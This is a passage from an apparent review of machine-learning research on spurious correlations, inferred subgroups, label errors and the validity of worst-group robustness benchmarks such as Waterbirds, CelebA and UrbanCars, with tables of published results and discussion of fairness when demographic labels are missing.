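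One example comes from a group of contradictory sentence pairs containing words with opposite meanings. The first sentence advises arriving before the crowds, and the second advises arriving shortly after opening time. An annotator changed "after" to "before", and the published table lists a change from "contradiction" to "entailment", the label for a second sentence that follows from the first. But the edit removed the conflict between the sentences, so a model that understood them might change its answer too. An edit can show that a model relies on a spurious feature only if the correct answer stays the same.

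### Starting from a description

Other methods start with a description and look for examples that fit it. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaVision, a system that retrieves images from a very large collection to match a user's description of a group. The user marks where the model is wrong, and this guides the next search. Groups that users found this way had failure rates two to three times those of groups found by automatically clustering errors.

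*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents the two approaches as complementary. Automatic discovery can suggest a hypothesis, and the paper's tool, SemSlicer, then tries to collect every example that fits the stated criterion to test the hypothesis. A weakness of starting from descriptions is that nobody may think of the right one. *GH-ESD* (2025), which generates hypotheses automatically, acknowledges that they may be incomplete and recommends combining automated discovery more closely with human reasoning.

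*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) turns descriptions into rules that a computer can run. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks for it. UNMASK keeps the rules that are linked to a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part.

It then tests whether a classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another model checks that the label is still correct. A human reviewer found that the label was still correct in 94 of 100 accepted edits. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows the results for the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa.

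| Dataset | Rules tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| IMDB film reviews | 8 | 0 | Not tested |
| SST-2 film reviews | 5 | 0 | Not tested |

A group can therefore be easy to describe and strongly linked to a label even when there is no evidence that the classifier relies on the link. On MultiNLI, the rule with the strongest link covers pairs with words such as "always" in the first sentence and words such as "never" in the second. It failed the test for both classifiers, but the test used only 27 edited pairs. The average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. The classifiers may use both patterns, with too few examples to confirm the first.

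A rule's description can also be wrong. One MultiNLI rule is supposed to find contradictory absolute terms in the two sentences, but its code selects pairs in which exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". "He sings" followed by "He never sings" qualifies, although the first sentence has no absolute term. An IMDB rule for the word "favorite" in a negative context accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so the word "know" counts as negative context. Someone who read only the descriptions would be wrong about which texts are in these groups.

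A pattern that the classifier uses may not be spurious, even if it is described accurately. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. UNMASK lists this pattern as spurious, but rudeness is part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava themselves say that sentiment words in film reviews are part of what the task measures, and a similar argument applies to insults. The editing test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but people still have to decide whether the classifier should use it.

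### Checking how a model treats a named population

Six of UNMASK's ten CivilComments rules contain identity words, which together cover all of the benchmark's eight identities except "male" and "female". Missing these two did no obvious harm in training. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups from nine of the rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same approach with human labels. But a company that had to show how its filter treats comments about women could not use these rules to do it.

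When a law or policy names a population, a similar group can't take its place. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all of whom would repay a loan. An algorithm finds a coherent cluster of 500 part-time workers, 80% of them women.

| Applicants | Women approved | Men approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Outside the cluster | 420 of 600 | 810 of 900 | 82% |
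| Total | 78% | 90% | 84% |

The model approves a larger share of people inside the cluster than outside it, so a check based on the cluster would find no disadvantage. Yet the model approves 78% of the women and 90% of the men. The cluster is a real group that people can recognise, but comparing approval rates inside and outside it does not show whether the model disadvantages women.

Such a check can require group labels even where the law restricts their use. According to Lahoti and colleagues, US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions generally cover cases where the information is needed to test compliance with fair lending rules.

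Researchers have looked for ways to protect such groups when training data do not identify them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model's poor performance for a group can worsen over time. A speech recogniser trained on average loss may serve non-native speakers badly. Some of them stop using it, which leaves even fewer in the data for the next round of training. The paper proposes a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that needs no group labels and minimizes the worst loss over all distributions close to the training data. In a text autocomplete task, Hashimoto and colleagues found that this method made minority users more satisfied.

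This approach can protect a group that nobody has identified, provided the group is large enough. If group $g$ makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of $n$ examples, its average loss $L_g$ can't exceed the loss on the worst set of that size:

$$L_g \leq \max_{|S| \geq \alpha n} L_S.$$

The guarantee is demanding because all of a classifier's mistakes might fall in one group. If a classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 people, its 95% overall accuracy guarantees only 75% accuracy for a protected group of 200. To guarantee 90% for every possible group of that size, it could make at most 20 mistakes in total. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) adds that the guarantee requires knowing the group's size and applies only to fairness defined by how well the model serves each group. The guarantee would not show, for instance, whether a lender approves men and women at the same rate.

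ARL narrows the problem to errors that the adversary can locate from the inputs and labels. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the training data but used them in testing. The table shows the lowest score for any protected group, where the score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Dataset | ERM | Weighting by known groups | DRO without groups | ARL |
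|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL had the highest scores on Adult and LSAC, even though one of the other methods was given the groups. On COMPAS it did slightly worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the COMPAS labels are noisy and the protected groups are harder to identify from the other data. A simple model could predict race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures are hard to compare without knowing the size of each group, because always guessing the largest group can also give high accuracy.

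Training without demographic labels can therefore help protected groups, but the researchers needed those labels to check whether it did. Lahoti and colleagues call this a limitation, since a real application may not have the labels for evaluation.

Results for named groups can also reveal a harm that an overall score does not show. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's rules with a training method that discourages a classifier from relying on the patterns the rules identify, and compared them with three simpler ways of finding patterns. Average accuracy over the 16 CivilComments groups differed by less than 0.6 points. But for each of the eight identities, the classifier trained with UNMASK's rules was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the simpler methods were on average. A moderation team using it would remove fewer harmless comments about Muslims, but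 leave up more toxic ones.

### People whom fixed categories miss

A fixed list of categories can also hide people for whom a model works badly. Suppose a face recognition system is tested on 100 people in each of four groups: light-skinned men, light-skinned women, dark-skinned men and dark-skinned women. It makes 5 errors on each of the first three groups and 35 on dark-skinned women. If errors are reported only by gender and by skin tone separately, the rate is 20% for women and 20% for dark-skinned people, which hides the 35% rate for dark-skinned women. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) gives such interactions between demographic variables as one reason why the worst-off groups are hard to find.

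Adding every combination to the list would solve this example but not the general problem. The groups would soon become too small to measure, and some people would still have no category. The US credit rule, for instance, has no category for the non-native speakers in Hashimoto and colleagues' example. National origin is related to language, but it would combine immigrants who grew up speaking English with those who learned it as adults.

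Inferred groups can help find these people. A lender might discover a cluster of creditworthy applicants whom its model often rejects, and notice that many of them have recently moved to the country. It could turn that description into a rule and measure the rejection rate among all new applicants who fit it. If the problem was real, the lender could add the group to its regular checks, but it would still have to report the results for women and men.

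## What does disagreement reveal about the benchmarks?

When an algorithm puts a photograph in a different group from its human label, either the algorithm or the person who labelled the photograph may have made a mistake. The photograph may also fit neither group well, or the algorithm may be responding to a feature that nobody labelled. Precision and recall count all of these cases as errors by the algorithm. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine and test the disputed images.

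### Five causes and their tests

| Cause | Possible example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by the algorithm | An open lake in the "land" group | Infer the groups again with other random seeds and models | The image changes groups from run to run |
| Wrong human label | A woman recorded as a man | Ask raters who see neither the label nor the inferred group | The raters agree with one another but not with the label |
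| Ambiguous case | A lake shore with trees | Ask the same raters | The raters disagree with one another |
| Continuous attribute forced into two values | Dark blond hair | Ask the raters to place each image on a scale | The raters agree on a position close to the cut-off |
| Attribute that nobody labelled | Hair length | Edit only that feature and infer the groups again | The image changes groups |

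Repetition catches only unstable errors, so it helps to include models with different pretraining.

Editing is easiest when a program built the images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make pairs of Waterbirds images that show the same bird with and without its original background. For an image $x$ and its edited version $x'$, they measure

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x'),$$

where $z_c$ is the classifier's score for the class it predicted from the original image. A positive value means that the background supported the prediction. They discard pairs in which the edit changed something else or left visible traces. The same pairs could show whether an inferred group depends on the background.

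A classifier's accuracy on the disputed examples also shows whether the disagreement matters. Suppose an algorithm groups 500 blond women with the men. If an ERM classifier gets 96% of the other blond women right but only 70% of these 500, the overall accuracy for the human-labelled group hides a weakness, even if every label is correct. If it gets 96% of both right, the disagreement makes no difference to its accuracy. The classifier should not be the one whose mistakes defined the groups, because it would do badly on the disputed examples by construction.

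### Label errors in Waterbirds

The background labels in Waterbirds correctly record the category of each source photograph, but they can still describe an image poorly. For example, some scenes labeled as water are full of trees, and GIC grouped them with the land scenes.

The bird labels contain errors. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", and blamed similar species names. A text search for "tern", for instance, also matches "Western meadowlark". They also found background photographs that already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds.

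On the corrected dataset, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the original. The corrections may not account for the whole difference, because the two figures come from different training set-ups. But other papers report between 57% and 73% for ERM with a similar network on the original data, and 80.8% is above that entire range, so the label errors probably did lower the earlier scores. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected data, 8.5 points above ERM, whereas the gap was 18.8 points in Liu and colleagues' results on the original data.

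A few wrong labels can have a large effect because the minority groups are small. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird counts as a waterbird on land, a group with only 56 training images. If 5% of that group's test images had this error, a classifier that recognised every bird would score 95% on it.

Comparing inferred groups with human labels would not reveal this error, because both would probably put the image in the same wrong group. The human labels put it in a minority group because they pair "waterbird" with land. A method that infers groups from a model's mistakes would probably put it there too, because the model would predict "landbird" and the wrong label would make this count as a mistake.

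CUB, the source of the bird photographs, has its own label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of how classifiers tell similar categories apart, used corrected species labels and dropped 119 images whose true species was not among CUB's categories. Many species errors would not affect Waterbirds, since a tern labelled as a gull is still a waterbird.

### Label errors in CelebA

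In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators label faces independently. The annotators were at least 95% consistent on only 12 of 40 common attributes, and their consistency was essentially random on high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face. CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate appearances of faces, of which 10 to 860 (0.2% to 17%) have contradictory labels, depending on the attribute.

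These results show that some labels are wrong and others are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues estimate that as many as 40% of the labels that say a person has a beard are wrong. Annotators can judge this attribute with more than 95% consistency, so ambiguity does not explain most of those errors. Two careful people would often disagree about high cheekbones, so more careful annotation could not fix those labels. High cheekbones was one of the seven annotations that ZIN used in its best result on CelebA.

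Error rates can also differ between positive and negative labels. For "mouth slightly open", Wu and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the positive labels are wrong but only 2% of the negative ones. *MAAD-Face* (2020), which introduced another annotated face dataset, compared CelebA's labels with new manual ones and found that 85% of CelebA's were correct across all attributes.

Because error rates vary so much between attributes, these figures can't be used as the error rates of the gender and blond hair labels. But even a low rate would matter for blond men. If 1% of the blond women in the training set were mislabeled "male", the 1,387 "blond men" would include about 230 women, a sixth of the group. An algorithm that correctly left these women out would have lower recall.

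*Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) describes a way to check labels that takes less work than relabelling everything. It compares the labels on several photographs of the same person and corrects inconsistent labels by combining the photographs. This works for attributes that rarely change between photographs, but not for those that often do, such as an open mouth.

### Images that belong partly to two groups

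Relabelling doesn't help when a scene contains both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show such images from Waterbirds and argue that training should not force each into a single group. Their method, PG-DRO, gives every image a probability of belonging to each group.

It first trains a small classifier on examples with human group labels to estimate $\hat P(a \mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ has the value $a$ of the spurious attribute. The class label $y_i$ stays fixed, so the membership of image $i$ in group $g$ is

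$$Q_{ig} = \begin{cases} \hat P(a \mid x_i) & \text{if } g = (y_i, a), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

PG-DRO then minimizes

$$\max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i Q_{ig}\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

If a landbird's background is "water" with probability 0.6, then 60% of its loss counts towards landbirds on water and 40% towards landbirds on land. The size of a group, $\tilde n_g$, is the sum of its members' probabilities. The term with the constant $C$ gives more weight to small groups, where a low training loss is less reliable. With $C = 1$, it adds 0.13 for a group of 56 images and 0.02 for one of 3,498. When every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as Group DRO's with the same adjustment for group size.

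| Method | Human group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| PG-DRO | Validation set | 91.0% ± 0.6 | 90.0% ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% ± 0.9 | 88.7% ± 1.5 |

PG-DRO did as well as Group DRO with far fewer human labels, and its lead on both datasets is within the variation between runs. With labels for only 988 CelebA photographs, it still reached 89.4%. Ghosal and Li also report that PG-DRO beat Group DRO whichever method they used to estimate the groups. That comparison is more informative about the probabilities, since rounding them to 0 or 1 discards information.

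Probabilities could improve scores whether or not the scenes are ambiguous, so better scores don't show that ambiguity was the reason. A probability of 0.6 can mean that the scene is mostly water, or that the small classifier is unsure about a scene that any person would call water. Raters could tell the two cases apart by judging the images that received middling probabilities.

Probabilities estimated this way are also a poor substitute for measuring a continuous attribute. A program could measure the share of water in a scene directly, and raters could place hair colour on a scale from dark to light. If the disputed images clustered around the middle of the scale, the disagreement would mostly reflect where annotators set the cutoff between categories. The ginger-haired celebrity labelled blond in CelebA may be a borderline case of this kind. PG-DRO would not help there, because hair colour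 is the class label, which PG-DRO treats as certain.

The final score has the same limitation. PG-DRO trains with partial group membership, but the test still assigns each image entirely to one group. If raters split 60/40 on an image, a benchmark could instead count it 60% towards one group's accuracy and 40% towards the other's.

### Two methods that point to short hair

GIC and AGRO infer groups differently, but on CelebA the groups from both methods are related to short hair and hats. GIC, which compares two datasets, tends to place women with short or covered hair among the men. AGRO searches for groups with a high loss, and Paranjape and colleagues report that its groups revealed that non-blond hair correlates with hats, sunglasses and short hair.

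Two methods with different objectives would be less likely to both arrive at hair length if it were irrelevant, so their agreement suggests that the gender labels miss an attribute that affects classifiers. However, the methods are not independent, since both learned from the same photographs and hair-colour labels. In both cases, people also chose the words "short hair" after looking at examples.

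Hats may also matter because they hide blond hair, which would make an image hard to classify without making the hat a spurious attribute. CelebA's 40 annotations include hats and eyeglasses but not hair length, so researchers can already check how classifiers do on blond people who wear hats or eyeglasses.

Paranjape and colleagues measured accuracy on two other annotated attributes. They trained Group DRO with the gender labels and AGRO without group labels.

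| Blond people in CelebA | ERM | Group DRO, gender labels | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 39.6% | 86.8% | 69.2% |
| People with eyeglasses | 53.8% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| People with big noses | 69.4% | 92.5% | 87.1% |

AGRO was 17.6 points behind Group DRO on blond men but practically tied with it on people with eyeglasses. If the benchmark had used eyeglasses as its spurious attribute, AGRO would have seemed to work as well as human labels. Group DRO did well on all three groups, probably because they overlap. Many of the blond people with eyeglasses or big noses may be men.

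### A dataset with two shortcuts

In CelebA, nobody knows for certain which features mislead a classifier. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset in which two features are known to do so: the background and an object beside the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background can be urban or rural, and so can the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

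Each of the two features matches the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of the other. Combining the class with the two features gives eight groups. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* states that each class has 4,000 training images, which divide as follows.

| Background | Object | Share of class | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
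| Does not match | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Does not match | 4.75% | 190 |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 10 |

Suppose a benchmark labelled only the backgrounds, and an algorithm perfectly identified every image with a mismatched object. Only 5% of those images would also have a mismatched background, so the algorithm's precision and recall would both be 5%, the same as for a random selection of that size. Agreement with the labels would therefore not show whether an algorithm had found a real shortcut or had selected images at random.

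Training on such incomplete labels can also make a classifier rely more on the feature they leave out. If the groups combine the class with the background, a classifier that uses only the object is right 95% of the time in every group, so Group DRO does little to discourage this. With all eight groups, the same classifier would score 0% in half of them.

Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops when a feature doesn't match, compared with accuracy on data with the training set's proportions. They tested Group DRO with different labels, and JTT and EIIL with reference models trained for one or two passes.

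| Method | Groups from | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT | Reference model, one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT | Reference model, two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
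| EIIL | Reference model, one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | Reference model, two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

Reducing reliance on one shortcut raised reliance on the other, whether the groups came from labels or from an algorithm. Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap from 15.3 to 4.2 points but raised the object gap from 11.2 to 26.9. Labels for both features reduced both gaps. The rise of about two points for JTT after one pass is too small to mean much, since the test set has only 500 images.

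JTT and EIIL switched shortcuts because the reference model did. After one pass, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The inferred groups therefore mostly reflected the background after one pass and reflected the object more after two. This complicates the repetition test, because an image that changes groups when the training time changes may reflect a second shortcut rather than an error by the algorithm.

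With labels for only one of the two features, Group DRO still lost less accuracy than ERM on the rarest images, where both features were mismatched. But fixing that one shortcut made the model worse on images where only the other feature was mismatched.

Unlabelled shortcuts also occur in ordinary datasets. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, a version of the editing test. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model became much more likely to predict "carton". Nobody had labelled the watermark, so grouping images by the existing labels could not have exposed this shortcut.

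### Benchmarks that disagree with one another

In all of these cases, two groupings divide the same images differently. A separate problem is that benchmarks can rank the same methods differently when each keeps its own human-labelled groups. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined this problem in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published results for 22 methods.

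Methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much across methods on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the disagreement was not caused by one benchmark being too easy to tell the methods apart.

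Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- ERM failure: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

Checking convergent validity requires a way to say which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues compare them by how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. This depends on how often the attribute accompanies the label, how easily a model learns the attribute, and how easily it learns the label. They combine these factors in a statistic:

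$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_w$ and $Y_w$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, and $P$ is the probability that a model assigns to those labels. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with reweighting by group. $K$ is large when reweighting helps a lot on the worst group and near zero when it makes no difference.

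Each benchmark's agreement with every other benchmark was plotted against the difference in $K$. Agreement should fall as the difference grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply it falls, so a higher number is better. The middle columns give standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
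| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
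| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. They built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with a geographic attribute that models can hardly detect, so they expected it to fail. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The two datasets have the same $K$, which supports the statistic.

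The verdict on ImageNetBG fits the benchmark's set-up, in which the groups are the same as the classes because this version has no background labels. That may also be why Group DRO scored the same there whether it used human groups, XRM's groups or class labels.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. $K$ depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues say that values from BERT, which they use for text, cannot be compared with values from ResNet-50, which they use for images. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, so MultiNLI's low score for convergent validity must rest mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks. Part of Waterbirds' high score probably comes from its agreement with Citybirds, which is nearly a copy of it.

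Bell and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark. Its gender labels record an annotator's binary judgement, which they say reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

Leaving out the disputed benchmarks would barely change the comparison between XRM's groups and human ones. With Group DRO, the two were almost tied on average over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Without MultiNLI, XRM's groups average 83.1% and human ones 82.9%. Without CelebA as well, both average 80.15%.

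Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. The chosen method did best or tied for best on five of eight test datasets, though some gains were only a fraction of a point. On MetaShift, it scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

### K needs accurate labels too

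$K$ can't show whether human-labelled or inferred groups are better, because it depends on group labels, which determine both the worst group and the weights for $M_{\text{RW}}$. When Bell and colleagues flipped a growing share of the background labels in Waterbirds, $K$ became less able to detect the spurious correlation. Stromberg and colleagues' calculation suggests why. If flipping 5% of the labels halves the weight that reaches the true minority, the reweighted model becomes more like ERM, and the ratio between them moves towards one.

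A missing attribute could have the same effect as a noisy one. If annotators had labelled an irrelevant feature of UrbanCars, reweighting by that feature would do little and $K$ would be close to zero, even though the dataset contains two strong shortcuts. A low $K$ therefore means either that spurious correlations contribute little to the difficulty or that the labels miss the ones that do. Either could explain the $K$ of −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on group labels and leave benchmarks without such labels to future work.

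### Do current models still fail on these groups?

Most results on inferred groups come from ResNet-50 and BERT, networks introduced in 2015 and 2018. Researchers still use them. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on both. Newer models do better on some benchmarks, but the improvement is uneven.

Paranjape and colleagues used BEiT, an image model with stronger pretraining. Trained with ERM, it classified 90.2% of waterbirds on land correctly, but only 39.6% of blond men. Some methods that infer groups did worse than ERM on waterbirds on land, with JTT at 83.5% and EIIL at 78.8%, while AGRO and GEORGE reached 96.2%. BEiT makes few mistakes on the minority groups in Waterbirds, so JTT, which upweights misclassified training examples, has few minority examples to upweight.

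ERM did worse in Wang and Lu's experiments, which averaged results over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.8% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on UrbanCars. Group DRO reached 91.0% and 68.9%, so UrbanCars remained difficult even with human labels.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can classify photographs without training on the benchmark. They choose the description that best fits the image, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of them this way in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. The table shows the rank correlation between each model property and the model's score.

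| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA's worst group, but size had almost no relation to performance on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so size had no consistent effect.

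Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two sets of models may also differ in design. Some models may also score low because they never saw the UrbanCars training set and are bad at matching its cars to descriptions such as "a photo of a compact car".

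Backgrounds also still affect the image encoders inside these models, as Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report for CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images and achieved what they believe is the first worst-group accuracy above 90% in that setting. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds by roughly 4% to 14% over the best earlier method, depending on the model, so the earlier methods had not solved the problem.

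The largest model in Sarridis and colleagues' study has 3.6 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger commercial systems. With models that follow instructions, researchers can also name the spurious attribute in the prompt. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) asks Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model that reasons before it answers, whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird, and tells it to ignore the background. Nobody has to label the background in thousands of images, but somebody still has to know that it is the problem.
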